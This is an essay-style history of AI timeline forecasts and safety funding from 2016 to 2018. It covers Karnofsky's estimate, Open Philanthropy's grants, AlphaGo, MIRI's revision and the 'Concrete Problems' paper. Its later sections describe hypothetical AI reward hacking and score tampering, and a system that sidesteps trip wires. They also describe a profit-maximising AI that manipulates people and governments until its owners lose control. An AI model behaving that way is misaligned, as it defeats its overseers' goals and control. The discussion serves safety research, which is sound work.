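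Hardware forecasts usually estimate when a computer as powerful as the human brain will become affordable. Their answers vary widely because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude. One method implied that such a computer already cost about $3 an hour to run, while another implied that it would become affordable between 2042 and 2087. Matching a brain's computing power also doesn't guarantee matching its abilities. Muehlhauser noted that computers had probably been as powerful as a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home with others. He also thought that well-known hardware forecasts had probably influenced the experts in the surveys, which would make the agreement between the forecasts and the surveys weaker evidence than if they were independent.

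Muehlhauser's own 70% range for high-level machine intelligence was 10 to 120 years away, though he said he might answer 15 to 90 if asked again. In a 2013 essay for MIRI, he had listed a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI among the events that might disrupt a forecast. He now thought one could argue that this had been happening as he wrote the essay. AI products had become valuable enough for small improvements to be worth large sums, which attracted more investment and led to further improvements.

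### The argument from deep learning

Karnofsky relied mainly on reasoning about AI research itself, which he had worked through with Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and another machine learning researcher, Chris Olah. He began with the possibility that intelligence rests on a few broadly applicable algorithms. Many people he spoke to assumed instead that a machine scientist would need one method for reading papers, another for choosing questions and another for designing experiments, so AI would require a very large number of separate insights. Others thought that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms with slight modifications, in which case one advance could improve many abilities at once. Karnofsky thought that what was known about brains and AI fit both views, and he granted that much past progress in AI had come from specialised methods.

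He took deep learning as evidence for the second view. A single, fairly simple approach to fitting models to data had produced the ImageNet and Atari results and had also greatly improved speech recognition. On a standard test called Switchboard, older statistical models had an error rate of about 24% in 2011. Deep networks cut this to about 16% the same year and about 8% by 2015. Researchers were also using deep learning to caption images, translate phrases and generate pictures, though usually not at a human level.

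These examples show that the approach was broad, but not how broad. Daniel Dewey compiled them for Open Philanthropy, and he and the advisers chose examples they thought AI researchers had found impressive or surprising, so the list leaves out the problems on which deep learning had failed. Karnofsky himself understood that symbolic and logical reasoning had proved difficult to integrate into such systems.

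To work out what was still missing, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt met three other early-career researchers at Open Philanthropy's offices, and the six then worked on a document listing "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced. The number of problems was not clearly large. Many might have overlapping solutions, and extensions of deep learning might solve many of them. None clearly required decades of trial and error or further study of the brain. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, which had several identifiable steps that would be difficult and take a long time. He allowed that one problem, unsupervised learning (learning from data that nobody has labelled), might prove hard enough to slow the field dramatically.

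From this he concluded that there was a "live possibility" that deep learning, perhaps with one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI. That conclusion does not by itself yield a probability. The 10% came largely from the researchers working on the document, whose combined subjective estimates pointed to that figure or higher.

The argument therefore depends on whether six well-informed people would have recognised the main obstacles. If they would, a short list is good evidence that few remain. But researchers often discover what a problem involves only by working on it, and Karnofsky admitted that the group might have missed many core problems. His best defence was that the exercise could have come out differently, and he said he would have given a much lower probability if the list had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers' own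 odds had been lower. Much later survey dates, or a gap of several decades before computers matched the brain's processing power, would also have changed his thinking, but to a lesser extent.

He also distinguished his position from an argument he had rejected in 2012, that MIRI deserved support if there was even a tiny chance it was right. He did not think a probability should be called high just because it couldn't be proven low. For comparison, he gave stem-cell meat a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and gave the same estimate for a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers.

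### Objections and replies

Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were close friends of Karnofsky, who had met them through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He acknowledged that all three were relatively junior and not a representative sample of researchers, and that relying on them was risky. But he said that they were at the cutting edge of the field and that friendship let him have long, detailed discussions he could not have had otherwise. He knew of no comparable group willing to spend so much time on speculative work that was unlikely to advance their careers.

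Karnofsky reported in a companion post that Open Philanthropy had looked for outside criticism by asking 35 AI researchers it did not already know well for conversations, seeking out sceptics in particular. It spoke to 25, about three-quarters of whom were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of those he spoke to had not spent much time on AI risk. Their general support suggests that working researchers did not find his views absurd, but it does little to test the 10% estimate. Karnofsky still listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

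He did not try to answer the complaint that outsiders could not check his reasoning. Many of the conversations behind it were undocumented, and the researchers had not decided whether to publish their list of problems. He wrote that he could not realistically expect to be highly convincing, and that readers who wanted to share his view of the open problems would have to become experts or build trusting relationships with experts. Readers could check the survey figures and the recent progress, but not the step that produced his estimate.

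A more general objection was that earlier forecasts had failed. In reply, Karnofsky relied on Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study of the field's periods of optimism. Muehlhauser found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect, and the next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. Karnofsky concluded that there had been at least one false alarm but not a long series, so he saw little extra reason to distrust researchers in 2016.

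He also said there was a substantial chance he would have believed the optimists of that earlier period. This concession weakens his case more than he acknowledged. The best-informed researchers of the 1960s could also have told a funder that they saw no clear barrier, so his method of consulting such people might well have misled him then. The method had little record of success to offset even one false alarm, because there had been few periods in which leading researchers thought human-level AI was near.

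### What the forecast changed

Karnofsky said that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, AI risk would still have been important enough to be an Open Philanthropy focus area, but not such a high priority. He regarded 20 years as urgent because philanthropy often takes a long time to produce results, especially when it supports the growth of a new research field. At first, the extra commitment was mainly senior staff time, since he saw few projects ready for large grants.

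The forecast also made current safety research seem more worth funding. Karnofsky had long given weight to the argument that such work would be useless because AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived. He now thought this argument was much weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. Conversations about specific technical problems had also persuaded him that there was useful work to do regardless of the timeline. For example, a more capable system similar to DeepMind's Atari player might learn to tamper with its score signal instead of playing well. Researchers could begin to study problems like this in existing learning systems.

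Open Philanthropy's grants over the next year and a half differed greatly in size.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 for one year |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, also received $100,000 for its general work.

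The Berkeley grant helped launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. The centre's possible research topics included how a machine could learn human values from sources such as text and video. Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Russell's work several times, but talks about a new centre became more concrete only after it made AI risk a priority for 2016. It wanted to make safety research a recognised part of computer science so that more researchers could build careers in it.

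The 2016 grant to MIRI was MIRI's largest yet, but Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years and decided against it after a technical review. Its advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The same scenario had made AI risk urgent for Karnofsky, so the forecast that raised the field's priority also counted against its oldest research programme. Open Philanthropy made a larger grant in 2017, after a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding reviewed one MIRI result very positively. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) explains that, on balance, the advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical of MIRI's research.

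OpenAI received 60 times as much as MIRI had in 2016. The critic Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives the 20-year scenario as one reason for the size of the grant. If transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted a position inside a leading developer, which it expected to have more effect than funding any particular line of research.

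Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal connections on the grant page. Amodei, whose judgement had contributed to the 10% estimate, and Paul Christiano were by then researchers at OpenAI and still technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

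## AlphaGo and MIRI's 2017 revision of its timelines

In March 2016, two months before Karnofsky published his forecast, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, four games to one. A year later, MIRI cited AlphaGo when it announced that its senior staff now thought short timelines more likely than before. MIRI cared more about how DeepMind had built the program than about the win. AlphaGo combined methods that researchers mostly knew already, including the kind of network that won the ImageNet contest and the reinforcement learning behind the Atari system.

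### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had found a good enough formula for Go.

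*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce its search. The *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, so the program can concentrate on the promising ones. The *value network* estimates who will win from a position, so the program does not have to follow every line of play to the end.

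DeepMind trained the networks in three stages. First, a 13-layer policy network learned to predict strong players' moves from 30 million positions recorded on an online Go server. It predicted the player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. Next, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. Training raised the probability of moves from games it won and lowered the probability of moves from games it lost, and the improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Finally, the value network learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game. An earlier attempt had used whole games, in which neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network had memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

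During a game, AlphaGo uses these networks in a *tree search*, which explores possible continuations one path at a time. At each position along a path, the program follows the move with the highest total of

action value + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

The action value is the average result so far of the paths that went through that move. *P* is the probability the policy network gave the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose, with invented numbers and a constant of 1, that move A has an action value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.40 after nine tries. Its bonus is 0.04 and its total is 0.54. Move B has an action value of 0.45 and a probability of 0.30 after one try, so its bonus is 0.15 and its total is 0.60. The search tries B next because A's action value is only slightly higher and A has already been tried much more often.

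When a path reaches a new position, the program scores that position with the value network and with a *rollout*, a very fast game played to the end using a simpler policy. It averages the two scores and updates the action value of every move on the path. When its time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the one strengthened by self-play. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because people consider a more varied set of good moves. This version of AlphaGo therefore still relied on human knowledge, and it also used some features its designers had written by hand.

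### The matches and the forecasts

| Date | Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | 3–0 |
| Published October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | The version that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
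| Published October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, after longer training | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |

AlphaGo won its second game against Lee with the help of a move that had a one in 10,000 chance of being used, according to DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. Lee won the fourth game with an equally unlikely move.

DeepMind's 2016 paper described the victory over Fan Hui as a feat that people had thought at least a decade away. Several forecasts fit that description. In 2014, Bostrom guessed about a decade, assuming that programs would keep improving by roughly one dan, or amateur grade, a year. Rémi Coulom, who designed the leading program Crazy Stone, gave *Wired* a similar estimate the same year. David Levy, who had polled the computer chess championship in 1989 and had correctly predicted the year for chess, expected Go to take much longer. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he admits he told anyone who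 would listen that a program would reach world champion level at Go in about 2035.

Other forecasters came close to the actual date. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), which Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI progress, wrote just before the Lee match, cites Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in playing strength in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go within about four years. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, said in 2015 that it would take five years at most. Brundage knew of no careful survey of Go experts, so the claim that AlphaGo arrived ten years early depends on the few people whom journalists and authors happened to quote. Progress had also slowed for a time after 2011, which would have made a forecaster in 2014 more pessimistic than Yamashita.

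### What AlphaGo Zero removed

DeepMind announced a simpler and stronger program in October 2017. According to the company's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), the main change was that the program learned without any human games. It started with random moves and played only against itself. Its only input was the stones on the board, without the hand-designed features, and it did not use rollouts. One network replaced the earlier two and gave both the move probabilities and an estimate of the winner.

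The program could teach itself because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose unaided. If the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but the search ends up spending 60% of its tries there, training pushes the network's figure towards 60%. The next search then starts from a better network and finds better moves still. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, express this as an error that training tries to reduce:

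error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

Here *z* is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and *v* is the network's prediction of it. The sum runs over all moves, where π is the share that the search gave each move and *p* is the network's probability for it. The full formula also has a small term that discourages extreme parameter values.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version in all 100 games they played. For comparison, DeepMind trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better than it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later played previously unknown variations more often than these. It was late to learn ladders, a type of capture that human beginners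 learn in their first lessons.

### MIRI's revised estimate

MIRI revised its timelines in the spring of 2017, before AlphaGo Zero appeared. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) presents the thinking of Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director. It gives four lines of evidence, and notes that there were others:

- AI research had become more exciting and better funded, so it would probably attract more of the most talented people.
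- AGI was receiving more scholarly attention and was the stated goal of leading groups, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory.
- Research groups associated with AGI showed much clearer signs of profitability.
- Successes such as AlphaGo indicated that outperforming the best people at tasks like Go, without new conceptual breakthroughs, was easier than might have been expected.

Only the evidence from AlphaGo concerns how difficult AGI is. The rest, about talent, ambition and profit, concerns how much effort would go into AI. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky had already described much of that evidence, and it would have favoured shorter timelines even if AlphaGo had lost.

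AlphaGo impressed MIRI by showing that "contemporary techniques run into surprisingly few obstacles" when developers scale them up to a task as hard for people, and as dependent on pattern recognition, as professional Go. MIRI did not regard AlphaGo as a large conceptual advance, but this result led it to lower its estimate of how many major conceptual breakthroughs researchers would need before AI could rival people in other domains. The argument depends on how closely those domains resemble Go, and it leaves open how long each remaining breakthrough would take.

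In the 2017 revision, MIRI's research staff on average gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Individual researchers disagreed, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by then. MIRI published no percentages, so outsiders could not tell how far its estimate had moved. The new estimate may still have been no earlier than the median of 2035 that Muehlhauser had attributed to Yudkowsky in 2013.

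### The inference as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule gives a way to check how much a result like AlphaGo's should change someone's mind. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose a person starts with a 30% probability that AGI needs few further breakthroughs and a 70% probability that it needs many. If few are needed, the person thinks there was a 0.4 chance that known methods would master Go by 2016. If many are needed, the chance was only 0.15. After the win, the probability that few are needed is

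(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.225 ≈ 53%

The size of the update depends on the ratio of 0.4 to 0.15. If both chances had been ten times smaller, the win would have been far more surprising, but the updated probability would still be 53%. Astonishment at AlphaGo is therefore not enough to justify a large update without a reason to think the win was more likely in a world where AGI is close to existing methods.

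Heavy investment and hardware weaken that reason, because they could have produced the win whether or not AGI needs many breakthroughs. If a rich company with enough chips had a good chance of mastering Go even if many are needed, the second likelihood should be higher than 0.15. The first likelihood stays at 0.4 in the table.

| Chance of the win if many breakthroughs are needed | Resulting probability that few are needed |
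|---|---|
| 0.15 | 53% |
| 0.30 | 36% |
| 0.40 | 30% (no change) |

Someone can also change their mind a lot about how many breakthroughs AGI needs and change their timelines only a little. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving before 2035 if few breakthroughs are needed and a 5% chance if many are. The person's overall probability of AGI before 2035 was 12.5% before the match, and it rises to only about 18% even with the most favourable row of the table. They could go from thinking it unlikely that few breakthroughs remain to thinking it more likely than not, and their date estimate would still move only moderately, as MIRI's did.

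### How much did hardware explain?

Brundage had argued for a smaller update a year before MIRI's post. Adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional one, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, including some experts in computer Go, while only one or two people worked on Facebook's rival program.

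Brundage concluded that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before treating the win as a sign of general progress. But he also thought it significant that the methods kept improving as DeepMind gave them more computing power. This complicates the use of hardware as an objection to MIRI, which was inferring how many new ideas were still needed. If extra chips can take a known method from amateur to professional strength, then more hardware can sometimes achieve what people expected to require a new idea. Hardware is a stronger objection to the conclusion that researchers had become much better at designing algorithms.

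AlphaGo Zero answered some of these doubts. Brundage had said in advance that success through self-play alone should lead people to see the methods as more general, and the new program used no human data. It also played on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, whereas the version that beat Lee had used 48. Training it still took a huge amount of computation. DeepMind had the program play 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At the training speed of about 0.4 seconds a move, and assuming an average of 200 moves a game, one machine would have needed about 12 years to play them.

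### Performance trends and the JASON report

Before it published its revision, MIRI had told its newsletter readers about two less enthusiastic assessments. In the first, as MIRI summarised it, the data scientist Sarah Constantin argued that deep learning had broken the earlier trend in image and speech recognition but not in strategy games or language processing. Constantin also found that steadily adding processing power brought steady or diminishing gains in performance.

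If Go programs were continuing on their old path, AlphaGo's win was predictable, and about equally so whether AGI needs few breakthroughs or many. That would put the evidence near the bottom row of the table. MIRI could reply that nobody knew in advance that the path would continue past the best human players without a new concept. Earlier Go programs had been improving for a long time, after all. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, dates the first one to 1968, almost fifty years before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. Another reason Constantin expected AGI to take longer was a belief that intelligence requires something more like building models of the world than the pattern recognition of existing networks. AlphaGo's success did little to test that belief, because DeepMind gave it the rules of Go, which are a perfect model of its world.

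The other assessment came from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. In its report to the Department of Defense, JASON called claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed". It saw a revolution in AI but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". MIRI had not claimed to see an AGI revolution under way, and its combined estimate allowed a good chance that none would come for two decades. The two groups disagreed over whether rapid progress in narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which could only play Go, is evidence about general ones.

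### Go as a closed game

Go is unusually well suited to a learning program. Both players see the whole board, the rules determine what follows from each move, and every game ends with a clear winner. AlphaGo's search and self-play both rely on these properties, and self-play lets the program collect experience as fast as its chips can run. A program learning to control a robot or manage a business has no comparable simulator. For this reason, one LessWrong regular who worked in machine learning called Go a toy problem and thought the win should move anyone's AGI date only slightly earlier.

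Yudkowsky had drawn a broader lesson from AlphaGo's success, which suggested to him that the human brain was easier to match than he had supposed. He reasoned that if evolution had given people some powerful, general and hard-to-copy way of thinking, it ought to show in Go. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[Link] AlphaGo* objected that this argument "proves too much". Go players presumably use the same brain mechanisms as chess players, the commenter argued, so people could have said the same when computers mastered draughts or chess, and those victories did not lead to AGI.

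Yudkowsky responded by comparing AlphaGo's methods with those of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's techniques were hard to use for anything else, so people mainly learned that chess was easier than it looked. AlphaGo seemed to him to apply fairly general techniques to a special case. The distinction is reasonable, because very similar networks had already succeeded with photographs and Atari games. But all of these tasks came with either a large set of labelled examples or a reliable score that was easy to compute, and the objection about closed games applies to any task that has neither.

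### Hanson and Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived an older argument between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had debated whether an AI could "foom", meaning improve so quickly that one small project would overtake the rest of the world. Timelines concern when AI will reach a certain level and foom concerns how fast it will improve after that, but both depend on whether general intelligence comes from a few powerful ideas or from a vast accumulation of knowledge and specialised parts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints their exchange.

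Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson's position, accumulated human knowledge would keep any one system from advancing too fast, and adapting AI to a new field would require components from many companies. But a single laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero with a simple design, and the program had become stronger without using centuries of human Go knowledge. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never having seriously threatened a professional to far beyond human strength, without the program rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not expected this and would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

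He also answered the point about closed games by saying that people had taken centuries to learn Go even though it is closed. The comparison favours the program less if one counts games instead of days, since a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. AlphaGo Zero learned quickly because it could practise quickly, and that advantage shrinks wherever practice takes place in the physical world. But the human tradition it surpassed also rested on millions of games, played by many people.

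Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple, general tools exist. Computers sort lists and fit statistical models far better than people do, and AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. In his experience of software, people solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of these tools, and the hard part is managing the complexity. He expected the same of a system as broad as the world economy. He thought the relevant evidence would be how complex the broadest capable systems turn out to be, and that a program for one game provides little of it. He also repeated his earlier estimate that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries.

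Hanson's objection was the most direct challenge to MIRI's inference, because it disputed the step from Go to everything else. He was right that AlphaGo Zero showed no breadth, since DeepMind's method could learn other games but each trained network played only one. His claim that another simple tool could hardly count as evidence either way is harder to accept. In ImageNet, Atari and now Go, a learned network had replaced an assortment of hand-built parts, and someone who expects complexity to be unavoidable should find each further case a little surprising. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view suggested a fair test of whether AI systems would keep gaining abilities over many years without becoming more complicated, which one program could not settle. On a related point, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, agrees with Yudkowsky that Cyc, a project that tried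 to give computers common sense by having people enter facts, had poor prospects.

### The "fire alarm" essay

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published the same month as his post on AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that there would be no clear sign that it was time to start working on AI safety. A cautious person who found AlphaGo ambiguous might otherwise have preferred to wait for one.

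The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but the figure fell to 10% when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Yudkowsky's interpretation is that people are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm makes leaving socially acceptable because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but it doesn't make leaving socially acceptable. He expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would make it socially acceptable to act.

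Part of Yudkowsky's case was historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to success could be so wrong, others had even less chance of seeing it coming. Yudkowsky accepted that such examples cannot show that AGI is near, since people also said "fifty years" about many things that were indeed fifty years off. His point was that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether success is two years away or fifty.

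Yudkowsky also doubted that confident long-range forecasts had much reasoning behind them. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was very far away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said that a robot could not unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another said that AI could not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the meaning of a pronoun depends on common sense. The best systems were then scoring 50% to 60%, but within months a paper reported about 70%. Yudkowsky said that the prediction had not failed. Still, the researcher had less room for error than the panel's confidence about AGI implied.

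Yudkowsky also argued that researchers' daily work would not warn them that AGI was near. He believed they thought AGI was distant because their tools were hard to use and their systems seemed stupid. But tools improve quickly, and he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier. Researchers at the frontier would still find their work difficult just before AGI arrived, because they are paid to work on the hard parts.

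One reader illustrated the general problem with a 20-sided die. Someone rolling it until it shows a one should expect, before every roll including the last, to need 20 more. If breakthroughs arrive like that, a sensible forecast can stay the same until AGI appears. Another reader pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and suggested that researchers could agree on a signal in advance and practise taking it seriously. Yudkowsky's argument does not rule this out, but it suggests that when the signal came, many would say the chosen task had turned out to be easier than they thought, as people had done with chess.

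Yudkowsky said he did not know whether AlphaGo was a sign of AGI within ten years, and that nobody else knew either. This is compatible with MIRI's revision, because a result can justify raising a probability somewhat even if reasonable people disagree about what it means. The essay advised starting safety research without waiting for agreement.

### What MIRI changed

MIRI drew two conclusions from its new estimate. The first was that its relationships with existing leaders in AI and AI safety mattered more. If AGI came soon, important new organisations would have less time to appear, so the current ones would probably have more influence over the outcome. MIRI cut back on general outreach and focused on exchanging ideas with OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. It was already working on a joint research project with DeepMind. Open Philanthropy had used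 much the same reasoning that March to justify its large grant to OpenAI.

The second consequence was for research, since a shorter timeline rules out some projects that would take too long to produce useful results. It also makes AGI more likely to resemble present-day machine learning, because the field has less time to replace its methods. In 2013 Yudkowsky had said that MIRI's theory would help only a project that built on it from the start. DeepMind had built AlphaGo without that theory, so as it became more likely that AGI would develop from similar systems, MIRI had a greater need for ideas that applied to them.

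MIRI had already been moving in both directions, and its plans for 2017 were far from the emergency response that Muehlhauser had imagined four years earlier. It expected to spend about $2.25 million, up from $1.75 million in 2016, and it continued its mathematical work but planned to keep some exploratory research private. Muehlhauser would have spent emergency money on mathematicians, but MIRI was now also recruiting software engineers to implement and test safety ideas related to machine learning.

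## Safety research on machine-learning systems, 2016 to 2018

In June 2016, before MIRI began recruiting engineers to test safety ideas, six researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI published a list of safety problems that machine learning researchers could study by experiment. The six included Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, who had helped Karnofsky arrive at his 10% forecast, and Paul Christiano, who had once worked on MIRI's mathematics. Over the next two and a half years, researchers trained agents from human judgements, built small test worlds in which ordinary learning systems misbehaved, and proposed ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for a person to check.

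### The cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues examined accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a learning system's designers did not intend. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Their main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and they described five ways it could go wrong.

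The robot could cause *side effects*. If it earns a reward only for moving a box across a room, it will knock over a vase in its path whenever going round takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else the robot might damage. A general penalty for changing the room is hard to define. If the robot compares the room with its starting state, it will also try to stop people from changing things. It could instead compare the room with what would have happened had it done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is holding a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence, using a standard measure of how precisely an agent controls its surroundings. On this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The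 robot could also improve its score by smashing the vase at once, because that removes the option of smashing it later.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for cleaning up messes can make more of them. If a designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot might pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues suggested several partial defences. Designers could cap the reward, although a cap would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. They could also plant "trip wires", which are weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, and shut the system down if it exploited one, although a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere.

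*Scalable oversight* is the problem of training a system when its true goal takes too long to check every time. A cleaning robot's goal might be an office that would still satisfy its users after hours of inspection, but nobody can inspect it that thoroughly for every training example. The robot must learn mostly from signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues proposed showing a system its true reward only occasionally and letting it learn which of the easier signals predict that reward. The robot would then have a reason not to hide dirt under a rug, because hiding it would make the user's reaction a poorer guide to the true reward.

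*Safe exploration* matters because a learning system has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Programmers can prevent a few known disasters, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they cannot do this for every disaster that might happen to a system running a power grid. Such a system could practise in simulation, or explore freely only in situations from which a trusted controller could still recover.

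The robot might also meet conditions that differ from its training, a problem known as *distributional shift*. It might clean an office with harsh chemicals it had learned to use in factories, or wash an office pet with soap. Learning systems often make such mistakes with great confidence. Some of the six had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident errors on noisy ones. The six wanted systems that could recognise when they were performing badly, and then act cautiously or ask a person.

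For each problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that a small team could run. A researcher could scatter vases around a simulated room, move them after every attempt, and test whether an agent learned to avoid them without being told to. Another could show the agent its reward in only 10% of attempts and measure how much this slowed learning. Researchers had already studied some of these topics extensively, particularly safe exploration, so part of the paper's contribution was to present existing machine learning questions as safety questions. The paper contrasted its approach with MIRI's work, which it described as more philosophical and not much focused on modern machine learning.

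### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

*Concrete Problems* gave no date for AGI and did not assume that AGI would resemble existing systems. In November 2016, Christiano argued that researchers should take seriously the possibility that it would. He used the term *prosaic AGI* for AGI built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works, and thought that aligning it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

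Christiano expected that a superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely use reinforcement learning. Researchers knew how to train such a system to maximise something a computer can calculate, but not to do what people want. He imagined software that ran a company and maximised its profit. The shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled the hardware and the reward, and the law could restrain the software. A more powerful version might make money by manipulating people and influencing governments, and its owners could lose control of it. Developers could agree to use only restricted systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage.

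Christiano thought that researchers would learn little by waiting until they knew what AGI looks like, because the known alignment proposals were still too vague to turn into code and depended only weakly on the details of a system's design. He also put a limit on the value of knowing those details. If a solution must fit one particular design, and researchers now work on the most likely one, which has a 25% chance of being right, then knowing the right design in advance would make their work at most four times as productive.

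Christiano put the probability of prosaic AGI above 10%. That is not high, but he expected any other kind of AGI to use many of the same techniques and so share some of the same problems. He also thought prosaic AGI was much more likely if AGI came early. Early AGI would leave less time and fewer people for safety work, so he guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as important if AGI arrived within 15 years as if it came later.

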